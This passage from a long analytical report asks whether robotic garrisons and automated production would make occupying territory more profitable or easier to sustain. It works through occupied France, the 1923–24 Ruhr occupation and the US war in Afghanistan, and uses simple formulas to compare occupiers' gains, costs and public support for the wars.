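Brooks also disputes Liberman's only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. One RAND estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with 64 per cent of that going to Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report to the Soviet premier put subsidies to the Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that the allies' own military spending more than made up for the subsidies. Brooks doubts that their armies were loyal enough to count as a benefit.

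Brooks bases his main argument on changes in production since the 1970s. Factories in several countries may now each make part of a car, so an invader who captures a transmission plant still has to get the engines elsewhere. Companies develop new technology through alliances with foreign partners, who would be reluctant to rely on a firm under occupation. Foreign investment is a cheaper way to get the same things. By 1989 American parent companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, which he sees as one reason the United States had no wish to conquer Canada.

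The fourth change is the growth of economies that depend on knowledge. Stephen Van Evera argued that such economies need a free press, foreign travel and computers, all of which an occupier would have to restrict. Liberman replied that computer databases, cameras and miniature microphones have "more Orwellian than libertarian applications". His reply looks stronger now than in 1996, because software can search far more of what the cameras and microphones record.

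Brooks also raises objections that surveillance would not overcome. Skilled people can flee, and machines may be of little use without the workers who know them. Investors will not fund risky ideas if they expect the occupier to confiscate the profits. Like Gartzke, Brooks thinks skilled work is hard to supervise, and he adds that closer supervision tends to reduce innovation. These arguments are mostly deductive, and Brooks acknowledges that too few advanced countries have been conquered since 1945 to test them properly.

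Liberman's later work puts more weight on what survives the invasion. *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (Kosenko and Liberman 2025) argues that the gains from conquest depend chiefly on how much the fighting destroys and how many people resist or flee. It estimates that the population of the five Ukrainian regions wholly or partly under Russian occupation has fallen from 11.4 million to at most 5 million. The 1940 campaign in France lasted only six weeks and left most of the industry and workforce in place, which a conqueror cannot count on.

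### A formula for the gain

The arguments on both sides concern three quantities, which fit into a simple formula:

*G* = *sY* − *C*

Here *G* is the occupier's annual net gain, *Y* is the territory's output under occupation, *s* is the share of that output the occupier extracts, and *C* is the cost of control. Conquest pays better than trade only if *G* also exceeds what the occupier would have gained by trading with the same country.

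For France in 1942, *Y* was 424 billion francs and *s* was about 37 per cent, so *sY* was 157 billion. *C* is uncertain, but a generous assumption is that the occupation took 100,000 German police, officials and guards, each costing five times French output per head, which was about 10,600 francs. On that assumption, *C* was about 5 billion francs and *G* was about 152 billion. French police cost Germany nothing, because French taxpayers paid them.

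If the French had refused to cooperate, Germany would have needed 800,000 German security personnel, at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, costing 42 billion francs. If output had also fallen to 350 billion and the share extracted to 20 per cent, *sY* would have been 70 billion and *G* only 28 billion. Most of the loss comes from lower extraction, and only 37 billion of it from the larger garrison. But the garrison would have hurt Germany beyond its financial cost, because Germany needed those men on the Eastern Front.

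If robots did the garrison's work for a tenth of the cost, *G* would rise from 28 billion to about 66 billion, still less than half of what cooperation yielded. Cheap enforcement is therefore a poor substitute for willing officials and workers in a rich industrial country.

The result is different in a poor country. If a foreign soldier costs 100 times the local output per head, a garrison of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants costs twice what the whole territory produces, so no rate of extraction can cover it. If the garrison cost a tenth as much, it would take 20 per cent of output, and an occupier that extracted 30 per cent would come out ahead. Gartzke's prediction that automation will revive colonial rule is most plausible in such places, especially those with oil or minerals.

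### If machines produced the output

Automated production would affect all three terms. It would raise *Y* by removing the losses from strikes and slow work, as long as the machines had power, materials and spare parts. Brooks's problem of supervising skilled workers, who can hide how hard they are working, would largely disappear. His point about scattered production would still hold, because an automated transmission plant still needs someone to supply the engines.

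An occupier could also extract a larger share of output if machines replaced workers. Even a ruthless occupier has to leave workers enough to live on, or they can't work. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports the economists' conclusion that France's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Machines need only energy and maintenance, so an occupier could take nearly everything else they made.

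The effect on *C* is harder to predict. An occupier might have to guard only the factories, mines and power lines rather than control a whole population. But people who no longer earn a living from those factories have less reason to protect them, and a few saboteurs can badly damage a power line. An occupier could avoid the problem by building the same machines at home, unless it needed something it could not move, such as an ore deposit.

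Inhabitants would lose much of their bargaining power along with their jobs. That power was real but limited under German occupation. In late 1942 the German police chiefs in France restrained their own officials who wanted to resume mass deportations, because they had to consider public order, the fight against the resistance and France's large contribution to the war economy. In February 1941 the Germans crushed a general strike in Amsterdam against the persecution of the Jews. They learned from it to avoid open brutality that might disrupt production, but they continued the deportations by quieter means.

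### People the ruler does not need

In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) share Kulveit and colleagues' worry that governments living on AI profits could neglect their citizens, as some oil states do. Norway, however, uses its oil income to support a generous welfare state, and several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens, partly to keep them loyal. Those rulers live among their citizens and could lose power if enough people revolted. A foreign occupier has weaker reasons to share the income, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger of neglect.

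The French figures show how neglect alone could be disastrous. After the payments of 1942, about 6,700 francs of output per person remained in France. If machines had produced nine tenths of the output and Germany had taken the machines' entire share, the inhabitants would have had about 1,060 francs each, even with no tax on their own output. They could have grown more food and worked for one another, but only if the occupier had left them enough land and power.

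An occupier might also decide that the inhabitants were not worth the cost of governing. In the same example, a 37 per cent tax on their remaining output would raise 16 billion francs, too little to fund a garrison costing 42 billion but more than enough for robots costing 4 billion. Cheap enforcement could therefore weaken the financial motive for driving people out, although it would also make expulsion easier.

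The Nazi leadership first planned to strip France of most of its industry and return it to farming. It dropped the plan when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42 and Germany needed French factories. In much of Eastern Europe, Germany wanted the land more than the people living on it. In *Occupied*, Roshwald describes plans for German colonists to run vast plantations in conquered Soviet territory, where the local people would be enslaved or their numbers reduced by mass starvation.

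Racism explains much of that difference, so Eastern Europe does not simply show how a ruler treats subjects it has no use for. Being useful did not guarantee anyone's safety. Germany murdered Jews whose work it could have used, and its growing need for labour made its rule more ruthless in many places. But usefulness gave governments like Vichy something to bargain with and some German officials a practical reason for restraint. If production were automated, the inhabitants would have to rely much more on the occupier's own laws and public, and on other states willing to intervene or take in refugees.

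## The Ruhr, 1923–24: replacing workers who refused to serve

Germany could run occupied France with a few thousand police because French officials and workers stayed at their posts. Seventeen years before that occupation, on 11 January 1923, French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's centre of coal mining, steel and heavy engineering. German railwaymen, miners and officials refused to work for them, so the occupiers brought in their own staff.

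France and Belgium had come to collect the reparations Germany owed under the peace treaty of 1919. Germany had stopped paying in cash the previous summer and kept sending less coal than it owed. *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks, 1978) counts the coal default of January 1923 as the thirty-fourth in thirty-six months. The original plan needed very few outsiders. General Jean Degoutte, the French commander, set up a control mission, MICUM, whose purpose, according to German History in Documents and Images, was to keep coal and coke coming. Soldiers would protect its 72 experts, mostly engineers, while they directed German firms.

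The plan failed within days. The chronology *January 1923* records that on 13 January the German government told all civil servants not to obey the occupiers' orders. It prescribed no particular methods but asked people to rely on "their knowledge of the details and facts", according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Mine staff refused to answer French officers' questions. Century Ireland reports that the occupiers arrested or expelled managers who ignored orders for reparation coal. The syndicate that sold the region's coal moved its headquarters and archives to Hamburg, out of French reach. Some railwaymen took down the signs in stations and signal boxes before they walked out.

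### Running the railways with outsiders

At the end of January, Degoutte first tried putting a handful of Frenchmen in selected stations in the territory west of the Rhine that the Allies had occupied since the war. He hoped that junior German staff would work under them, according to a cable in the Evening Post, *Left Bank of Rhine* (1923). A second Evening Post cable, *French Staff Too Small* (1923), put the French railway force at 3,500, one for every twenty of the 70,000 skilled men needed at the network's 700 stations. It also reported many derailments, including those of military trains. The numbers come from one correspondent, but they give an idea of how far short the first attempt fell.

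In March, France and Belgium created a joint railway authority, the Régie, to run the lines themselves and get the seized goods out, according to museum-digital. Many Germans boycotted its trains and threatened passengers who used them. The British, who occupied their own zone in the Rhineland, took no part in the Régie. A minister told Parliament that German personnel still ran the railways in the British zone "exactly as before" (Hansard, 1923).

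In early June 1923, French troops occupied the stations at Gelsenkirchen, Herne and several other towns, which put the last important railway in the Ruhr out of action. When the German railwaymen refused an offer to carry on working, the troops expelled some and locked the rest in the waiting rooms, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *The Ruhr* (1923).

Expulsion was the occupiers' main punishment, and it also freed housing for the incoming staff. In October the Reichsbahndirektion Karlsruhe's *Amtsblatt* (1923) printed a proclamation by the German president, which said the occupiers had driven more than 180,000 men, women and children from their homes. The president had reason to give a high figure, but French claims also suggest expulsion on a huge scale. According to the Waikato Times' *French Rule in Ruhr* (1923), the Paris newspaper Le Matin reported in August that 7,000 German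 railwaymen remained in the territory, down from 70,000 in March. If that is right, the occupiers had lost nine tenths of the people who knew the network, including any who might later have agreed to work for them.

### How much coal they moved

Germany's regular deliveries to France, Belgium and Luxembourg averaged about 1.3 million tons a month in 1922. The table compares that average with what the three countries obtained through the occupation, using estimates in Hansard from French and Belgian sources. It counts three tons of coke as four of coal. It excludes Italy, which kept receiving German coal as reparations throughout 1923.

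| Month | 1923 (thousand tons) | Share of 1922 average | 1924 (thousand tons) | Share of 1922 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | under 1% | 1,264 | 97% |
| February | 73 | 6% | 1,399 | 108% |
| March | 74 | 6% | 1,810 | 140% |
| April | 286 | 22% | 2,043 | 157% |
| May | 521 | 40% | 905 | 70% |
| June | 706 | 54% | 1,398 | 108% |
| July | 664 | 51% | 1,631 | 126% |
| August | 530 | 41% | 1,485 | 114% |
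| September | 547 | 42% | | |
| October | 561 | 43% | | |
| November | 843 | 65% | | |
| December | 1,056 | 81% | | |

Regular deliveries resumed in September 1924. The figure for July 1923 may be too high, because Hansard's entries for the separate countries add up to only 571,000 tons.

The occupiers got almost nothing for two months. German official figures in Time are consistent with this, showing 238,000 tons extracted in the first three months, when 4.2 million would otherwise have been due. Shipments then rose quickly to about half the old level in June before falling again. From February to September the occupiers got roughly 3.4 million tons, a third of what they would have received at the 1922 rate.

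Even that overstates how well they replaced the workforce, since much of the coal had already been mined. In March the French minister for public works, Yves Le Trocquer, counted a million tons of coal and 450,000 tons of coke lying in the north of the Ruhr alone, and hoped soon to move 4,000 tons a day, according to the New Zealand Herald's *French Make a Survey* (1923). Those heaps held the equivalent of 1.6 million tons of coal, equal to nearly half of what the occupiers shipped by the end of September. Time reported that French troops had seized 18 coke yards. Nobody published a breakdown of old stocks and new output, but loading coal from a heap is much easier than running a mine. Miners at Hamm refused to work the pits the French had seized and threatened to let them flood.

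### Why the resistance ended

The German government paid people not to work for the occupiers. It lent to idle firms, compensated them, and eventually covered between 60 and 100 per cent of wages in the Ruhr. It had also lost much of its tax revenue, so it printed the money. The mark fell from 17,000 to the dollar at the start of 1923 to 4.2 trillion at the peak of the inflation.

The occupiers also sealed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany. Food was exempt, but the blockade badly disrupted its delivery. In *Ruhr Occupation* (1914-1918-online, 2016), the historian Conan Fischer describes food riots, the first signs of collaboration, and the evacuation of 300,000 starving children to farms elsewhere in Germany. In August, strikes across the country brought down the chancellor, Wilhelm Cuno. His successor, Gustav Stresemann, called off passive resistance on 26 September.

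Marks blames the hyperinflation on German policy rather than on the occupation. The mark had been falling since the war, and its collapse let the government repay its domestic debts in worthless money. Even on her account, paying for the resistance from an empty treasury finally ruined the currency. A government with sounder finances might have kept the strike going longer.

The occupiers therefore won before they had solved their staffing problem, because they only had to wait until Germany could no longer bear the cost of resistance. In September they were still getting less than half the coal they had received when Germans mined and shipped it for them.

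### Whether the occupation paid

Shipments nearly doubled between October and December, after the resistance had ended and mine owners had begun signing delivery agreements with MICUM, and passed the 1922 average in February 1924. These figures fit Liberman's argument about ruthless invaders and his view that the occupation became profitable once resistance broke.

Marks's figures support him. She calculates that the occupation yielded nearly 900 million gold marks after all expenses, including the cost of occupying the Rhineland. By her figures, profits were modest at first and became substantial once resistance stopped.

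The occupation's early profits are doubtful. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923), the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, estimated that up to 1 May the occupation had cost 63.65 million francs and brought in 36 million in customs duties, licences, forest revenue and fines, plus about 36.68 million in seized coal and coke. That left a surplus of 9 million francs. But from February to April the occupiers received about 3.5 million tons less coal than in three average months of 1922. If Poincaré's estimate covers all the coal seized, he valued it at about 84 francs a ton, and at that price the missing coal was worth about 290 million francs.

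Whether to count that loss depends on what would have happened without the occupation. Marks argues that Britain's insistence on suspending German payments for four years had left France to choose between the Ruhr receipts and nothing. If so, France would not have received the missing coal anyway. But if Germany would have kept delivering at close to the old rate, France lost a great deal in the first eight months. The shortage did hurt French industry. French ironworks produced little more than 5 million tons of pig iron in 1923, less than half of what they could make, and the periodical France et Monde partly blamed a lack of coke, which it traced to the occupation.

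Fischer concludes that France drew little material benefit, and in *The Ruhr crisis 1923-1924* he calls the attempt to extract reparations by force "abortive". He stresses that France's finances then worsened and it turned to its allies, who wanted neither France nor Germany to dominate Europe. The franc was falling, and France needed American loans that the bank J. P. Morgan had to approve. In 1924 it accepted the Dawes Plan, an international scheme that restarted German payments on easier terms and backed them with a foreign loan.

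Marks agrees that France had to make concessions, although she calculates that the occupation made a profit. France gave up the Régie, the occupation itself and its dominant position on the commission that supervised reparations. Morgan's agents also insisted on terms that made it almost impossible to punish Germany for defaulting again. The last troops left in August 1925.

Liberman is right that coercion eventually produced a surplus, but 900 million gold marks was less than 1 per cent of the 132 billion that the Allies had demanded in 1921. France had also occupied the Ruhr to show that it could enforce the treaty, but it ended up less able to do so, partly because the franc had already been weak before the occupation. Still, a government that needs its allies' money cannot keep occupying territory they want it to leave, even if the mines are running well.

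### Which jobs outsiders could do

Soldiers could seize things from the first day. They could close a border, collect customs duties, fell timber, arrest a manager or guard a coke heap, and none of this took much local knowledge. Most of the non-coal receipts in Poincaré's statement came from such work.

Getting the trains running took longer. French engine drivers understood engines and signals in general, but they did not know the junctions, and the Germans had removed the signs that might have helped them. Shipments stayed tiny until April and reached half their former level only in June, the sixth month of the occupation. Imported crews could run a reduced service between a few loading points and the French border, but restoring ordinary traffic across a district with 700 stations was far harder.

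Sabotage added to the occupiers' work, since people who knew the lines could do a lot of damage with the trains already on them. Time reported that Germans once set nine driverless trains rolling towards Wesel, and two of them collided on a bridge over the Lippe.

Mining depended most heavily on its existing workers. The occupiers brought in some strike-breakers, but they came nowhere near replacing the Ruhr's miners, who knew the seams and kept the water out. The occupiers still needed the miners after the resistance ended. In May 1924, coal shipments to the occupiers fell by more than half from the month before, probably because of a lockout, described in Time, in which German employers and miners fought over working hours and overtime pay. The lockout affected more than a million men.

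### Railwaymen and machines

A robot working for an occupier would have much in common with an imported railwayman. Neither has relatives in the district for neighbours to threaten, or friends to lose by working for the enemy. Both lack the knowledge that local staff have built up over years, and both need guards and a steady supply of parts.

The big difference is that an occupier could add machines and software more easily than France could add railwaymen. Each railwayman France sent to the Ruhr left a job to fill at home and needed somewhere to live. In Mainz alone the French demanded 5,000 private rooms. Machines would not need housing, and software trained to run one signal box could be copied to hundreds of others. With enough machines in stock, an occupier might greatly shorten a near-empty period like that of February and March 1923.

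In other ways the railwaymen had an advantage over robots. They had spent their careers on similar equipment and could work out what an unlabelled lever did or clear a derailed wagon by hand. Robots work best in orderly places, and the Germans had made the Ruhr as disorderly as they could before they left.

Strikes could not stop an automated mine, but the mine would depend on maps, maintenance records and access codes. A departing owner could delete these or lock the system from abroad. In 1923 the coal syndicate had to move its archives to Hamburg to keep them from the French. A modern company could put its records out of an occupier's reach in minutes, without the miners' help.

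Machines would also have made it cheaper for France and Belgium to wait out the strike. Their force began at about 60,000 soldiers and grew to 100,000, and keeping it there strained governments already short of money. The strikers lasted more than eight months because most of Germany was unoccupied and its government could pay them. Strikers in a completely occupied country would have no such support unless foreign governments found a way to get money to them.

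## Afghanistan, 2001–21: whether casualties and public fatigue end occupations

In Afghanistan the outside power gave up first, unlike in the Ruhr, where the government paying for the resistance ran out of money before the occupiers gave up. The United States overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of the country, in late 2001. It kept troops there for almost twenty years before withdrawing in 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul before the last troops left. This was an occupation only in a loose sense, because a recognised Afghan government was formally in charge for most of that time, but it could not survive without American forces.

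A common explanation for retreats like the one from Afghanistan is that voters stop tolerating the deaths of their soldiers. If that were the only reason, an occupier with a robotic garrison could stay as long as it liked.

### Unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack asked why industrial powers kept losing to poorly armed nationalists after 1945. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still lost, although the insurgents could never have invaded France. The war was total for the insurgents because the enemy was in their own country, while France had many other concerns.

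Mack concludes that insurgents win by wearing down the other side's political ability to fight. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, but it left the government politically unable to send more troops. The United States never had more than a quarter of 1 per cent of its population in Vietnam, so it had plenty of people left to send, but the government did not have enough support to send them.

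In this account, deaths are only one of the burdens war places on citizens. A long war can also bring higher taxes, inflation and conscription, and it takes money from other things people want. Citizens accept these burdens when their country's survival is at stake, but dispute each of them when it isn't.

Mack also describes a dilemma for the stronger side. Soldiers spread out to control territory are easy to attack, but concentrating them leaves other places unguarded. Sending more soldiers solves this problem but makes the war less popular at home. Robots would ease the dilemma, because an occupier could add patrols without conscripting anyone. It would still have to pay for them, and would still care less about the territory than the inhabitants did.

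Mack compares a small number of wars, most of which the insurgents won, so his cases can't show how often unequal stakes lead to withdrawal. He also had to answer the objection that only democracies give up, since the Soviet Union had crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Portugal, then a dictatorship, was still fighting in Africa. Mack replied that in closed regimes the elite argue over the war among themselves, and pointed to Portuguese technocrats who wanted closer ties with Europe more than they wanted the colonies. Before his article appeared, Portuguese officers overthrew the regime, and the colonies soon became independent. That is good evidence for his view, but many of those officers were tired of fighting the war themselves, and a robotic army would have far fewer officers in that position.

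### How deaths affect public support

The political scientist John Mueller compared polls about the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support was high at first in both and fell in a similar way as American casualties mounted. Miller (2007), a blogger who quotes the technical passage of Mueller's 1973 book, gives the size of the effect: each tenfold rise in casualties lowered support by about 15 percentage points. As a formula:

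*S* = *a* − 15 log₁₀(*c*)

Here *S* is the percentage of people who support the war, *c* is total casualties so far and *a* is a constant that depends on the war and the wording of the question. Support falls by 15 points when casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and by another 15 when they reach 100,000. Each doubling lowers support by about 4.5 points, so an early casualty reduces it more than a later one. By this formula, robots that prevented nine tenths of an occupier's casualties would leave support 15 points higher. That could be enough to sustain a war that divides the public, but not one that most people already reject.

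However, total casualties and the length of a war can only increase, so a public that was simply getting tired of the war would produce much the same curve as one reacting to casualties.

In *Success Matters*, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) argued that the public's tolerance for casualties depends on whether people believe the war is right and whether they believe it is likely to succeed, and that the second belief matters more. They reanalysed published polls about Iraq and ran a series of their own. They divided the war into three phases and concluded that deaths hurt President Bush's approval ratings mainly in the second, between the end of the invasion and the handover of sovereignty in June 2004. In a 2006 exchange with Gelpi and Reifler, Louis Klarevas objected that the phases were artificial. This criticism is serious because moving the boundaries could change which deaths seem to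 matter.

Later work on Korea and Vietnam reaches conflicting conclusions about how much casualties affect public support. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) assembled longer series of polls, including rare ones that asked people whether they expected victory. Expectations of victory affected support among Americans of both parties, while casualties had a weak effect at most. Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, broke casualties down by date and by the dead soldiers' hometowns, and found a strong link with opinion. These results conflict less than they seem to, because voters are more likely to notice a funeral in their own town or a sudden run of months with heavy losses than a national running total. Heavy losses also make people doubt that the war can be won, so the effects of deaths and expected success are difficult to separate.

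The disagreement affects how much robots would help an occupier. If local and recent deaths drive opinion, replacing soldiers with machines would remove most of the public's reason to turn against an occupation. If expected success matters more, a robotic garrison that was making no progress would still lose public support, though it would attract less attention without soldiers' funerals.

Public tolerance for casualties also depends on the cause. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*, half of Americans called the Korean War a mistake by March 1952 and the Vietnam War by August 1968. Half said the same of the Iraq War in June 2004, when fewer than 1,000 Americans had died in it. Mueller attributed the difference to weaker public commitment to the cause.

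### Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia

Vietnam fits the casualty explanation best, though imperfectly. After the communists' Tet offensive in early 1968, the government refused the army's request for 200,000 more troops and President Johnson decided not to run again. More than 16,000 Americans died in the war that year. In 1972, when South Vietnamese soldiers were doing most of the ground fighting, fewer than 1,000 Americans died, but the United States still withdrew its last combat troops in 1973, two years before South Vietnam fell.

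In Lebanon, a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in their barracks in October 1983, and the American force left within months. It had come to help police a ceasefire, so few Americans thought they had much at stake there.

Gartzke cites Somalia as a case where insurgents drove out a superpower by killing 18 of its soldiers. But polls in RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas* (2005) show that Americans already preferred leaving Somalia by two to one before those soldiers died in Mogadishu, and the battle strengthened that preference. When insurgents in Iraq shot down a helicopter in November 2003 and killed 16 soldiers, support for the mission grew firmer instead, apparently because people thought it was more important and more likely to succeed than the one in Somalia.

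Politicians may overestimate how much the public minds casualties. In *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (2004), Lacquement writes that political, military and media elites widely believe Americans won't accept casualties, a belief he traces to Vietnam and says Lebanon and Somalia reinforced. A leader who believes this may withdraw before voters demand it. Robots could therefore prolong an occupation by easing the leader's fears, even if the public would have accepted more deaths.

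### Few deaths, and a withdrawal anyway

American deaths in Afghanistan peaked in 2010 and 2011, when about 100,000 American troops were there. More than 400 a year died in battle, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy. In the later years of the war the figure was below 25. By then Afghan soldiers and police had taken over most of the ground fighting, with American air support.

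Spending fell much less. At the peak it was close to $100 billion a year, or about $1 million for each American soldier in the country. In early 2018 a Pentagon official told senators that the war was costing about $45 billion a year, which was more than $3 million for each of the roughly 14,000 troops there. About $13 billion of the total went on American forces inside Afghanistan and $5 billion on Afghan forces, and much of the rest paid for logistics. A smaller garrison still needed bases, aircraft and a supply line to a landlocked country, and a garrison of robots would need them too.

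The United States had therefore already achieved much of what a robotic garrison is meant to provide, a long military presence in which few of its own people died. It maintained this for about six years, which suggests that low casualties delayed withdrawal.

American opposition to the Afghan war grew until about 2014 and then levelled off. In mid-September 2001, according to the Cato Institute, 77 per cent of Americans favoured military action, including ground troops, even if thousands of them might become casualties. In Gallup's early polls, fewer than one in ten called the war a mistake. That share had risen to 49 per cent by early 2014 and was 47 per cent in July 2021. Mueller's formula, which relates support to total casualties, gives a similar plateau. If total casualties grow by only 5 per cent, support falls by about a third of a percentage point. Most Americans favoured leaving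 when pollsters asked, but opposition was no higher in 2021 than in 2014, so a new surge in opposition does not explain the timing of the withdrawal.

In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw all American troops and contractors. The Taliban promised not to attack American forces, to keep Afghan territory from becoming a base for attacks on the United States or its allies, and to open talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in the negotiations. On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that the withdrawal would go ahead and finish by 11 September.

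Insurgents killed no American soldiers between the Doha agreement and 26 August 2021, when a suicide bomber killed 13 at Kabul airport during the evacuation. This lull is compatible with the casualty explanation, because the Taliban had agreed to spare the Americans in exchange for their withdrawal. In March 2021 they threatened to resume attacks on any foreign troops who stayed past 1 May. Biden therefore had to compare leaving with the deaths he expected if the troops stayed, and the lack of deaths over the previous year was a poor guide to how many there would be.

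The years before the Doha agreement are better evidence. The Taliban were still attacking Americans, few Americans were dying, and both Barack Obama and Donald Trump wanted to get out. Obama postponed his planned withdrawal after the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz in 2015. Trump sent more troops in 2017, against his campaign promises. Laurel Miller, a former American envoy, said his underlying message was that "the generals are making me" do it. Low casualties let both presidents put off leaving, though neither was persuaded that the United States should stay.

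In his speeches, Biden defended the withdrawal by arguing that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden and weakened al-Qaeda, which was why they had gone to Afghanistan. He said that terrorist groups had since spread to other countries, that competition with China needed the government's attention, and that nobody could say what would have to happen before the troops could leave. He also said he would not send another generation of Americans to fight there. Robots would have dealt with that last objection and perhaps reduced the expense, but they would not have given the United States a reason to want Afghanistan. Mack's argument about unequal stakes therefore explains the withdrawal better than the number of deaths does.

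Some officials thought the stakes justified staying. Daily Sabah reports that Generals Frank McKenzie and Mark Milley argued for keeping 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. A congressionally appointed study group likewise considered a few thousand troops a fairly inexpensive safeguard. A robotic force would have strengthened their case, since it would mainly have required money rather than risked soldiers' lives.

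### Why the Afghan army collapsed

Over two decades the United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army, air force and police. In this report's terms, these men were both collaborators and soldiers of a recognised state. The Americans could keep their own numbers low only because Afghans did the fighting. The target set in 2009 was 352,000 soldiers and police, or about 9 per 1,000 inhabitants based on Afghanistan's 2021 population, less than half the ratio in Malaya. The true number was lower because the payroll system failed to keep out fictitious names.

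Beginning on 6 August 2021, the Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days. A 2022 interim report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, called the withdrawal of American forces and contractors the "single most important factor" behind the Taliban's advance.

SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes several ways Afghan forces depended on the Americans. Air support failed first. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the Doha agreement. General Sami Sadat, who commanded Afghan troops in the south, said the new rules let American aircraft strike only Taliban fighters who were shooting within 150 metres of a checkpoint. The fighters could stop shooting, wait for the aircraft to leave for fuel, and start again.

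The Afghans' own aircraft could not fill the gap for long. Afghans had been able to do most of the maintenance on their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and American advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. The United States then moved them to American Black Hawks, partly because of its dispute with Russia and the difficulty of getting Russian parts. The change pushed the projected date for the air force's self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. In December 2020 Afghans did at most 40 per cent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft, and foreign contractors did the rest.

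The contractors left in mid-2021, and Sadat said that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months. Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, which draws on SIGAR's earlier work, calls the departure the "last straw" after years of warnings. The contractors tried to keep advising Afghan mechanics by video call, but they could not do repairs remotely, such as replacing a damaged rotor. Because the Taliban threatened the roads, many bases got their food and ammunition only by air, and soldiers in isolated posts ran out of bullets or died of wounds because there was no flight to take them to hospital.

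American-funded contractors also controlled the main inventory system and limited Afghan access to it out of concern about corruption. Field units kept their records on paper. According to former Afghan officials, once the contractors left, ministries had almost no way of finding out what was in their own warehouses. An occupier that automated local administration in the same way would gain control over officials it didn't trust, but those officials would be helpless if the system shut down or its operators left.

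Most districts changed hands through negotiated surrenders, which supply shortages only partly explain. Many soldiers had gone unpaid for months, and some commanders stole from food and fuel contracts. Few wanted to die for President Ashraf Ghani's government, which many Afghans considered corrupt. Soldiers had counted on American troops to prevent a complete defeat, as they had at Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018. Once soldiers could no longer count on that help, accepting the Taliban's offers of cash and amnesty was often the sensible choice.

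The Pentagon and the State Department refused SIGAR access to their staff, so much of this account relies on interviews with former Afghan commanders and officials, who had good reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon also disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions, but it had predicted the maintenance problem in its own assessments before the withdrawal. The evidence on aircraft is therefore stronger than the evidence on exactly what broke the soldiers' morale.

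The collapse is evidence both for and against robotic garrisons. The Taliban's offers of cash and amnesty would not have worked on robots. But aircraft had already replaced roads and some ground forces in Afghanistan, and they stopped flying when a fairly small number of technicians went home. An occupier that stayed could keep its technicians, though they would need protection. David Barno, a retired American general, told SIGAR that contractors could not have remained in such a dangerous country without soldiers. A robotic garrison would bring its own repair crews, and insurgents who could not kill soldiers would target those crews instead. The war in Ukraine helps to estimate what the crews would cost.

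### Whether robots make force more attractive

Afghanistan had a low-casualty garrison, but no robotic one, so it can't show directly how leaders and voters would react to machines. A simple model of the decision to fight helps to separate the possible effects. A government fights if

*pV* + *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of winning, *D* any political benefit at home and *C* the cost. Suppose that *V* is 100, *p* is 0.4, *D* is zero and *C* is 50. The expected gain is 40, so the government stays out. If robots raise the chance of success to 0.5 and cut the cost to 40, it expects to gain 50 and goes in.

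RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses a more elaborate game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only marginally to the incentive to use force. The United States could offset them by improving its own chances of winning and making it cheaper to mobilise, so that rivals believed it would defend the third country.

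The dissertation also tested Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Robotic technology made no significant difference, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the idea that voters will back any war in which machines do the fighting. It is weaker evidence about occupations, because people judging a proposed intervention have not yet lived through ten years of deaths and taxes to fund the war. Russian respondents may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

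In experimental wargames, national security professionals showed more restraint after an opponent shot down a drone than after it shot down an aircraft with people on board, and a survey experiment supported the result. A government might therefore be more willing to send machines into danger but less eager to retaliate when it loses some. In an occupied town, losing a patrol robot instead of a soldier would give the occupier less reason to punish the neighbourhood or to withdraw. However, the games concerned crises between states, where retaliation could lead to war. An occupier has less to fear from retaliating against lightly armed townspeople.

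Harm to the inhabitants may do little to restrain an occupier that no longer loses soldiers. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, concluded that Americans are extremely sensitive to American casualties but remarkably insensitive to foreign ones, including innocent civilians. The Russian respondents' interest in moral arguments suggests that such harm could matter more, as does the case of Algeria, where the French army's use of torture helped turn opinion in France against the war. Mack thought moral outrage grows when people see little at stake for themselves, but he also thought the harm the war did to the French caused more opposition than the harm it did to Algerians.

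People also have to know what is happening before they can object to it. Mack notes that American bombing drove more civilians from their homes in Laos than in Vietnam, but caused much less controversy because the government kept reporters out of the battle zones. Conscripts in Vietnam came home and talked about the war, but the operators of a robotic garrison would see the territory mostly through cameras that the occupier owned, and could be forbidden to discuss the footage.

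## Iraq, 2003–11: how insurgents adapted to a better-equipped occupier

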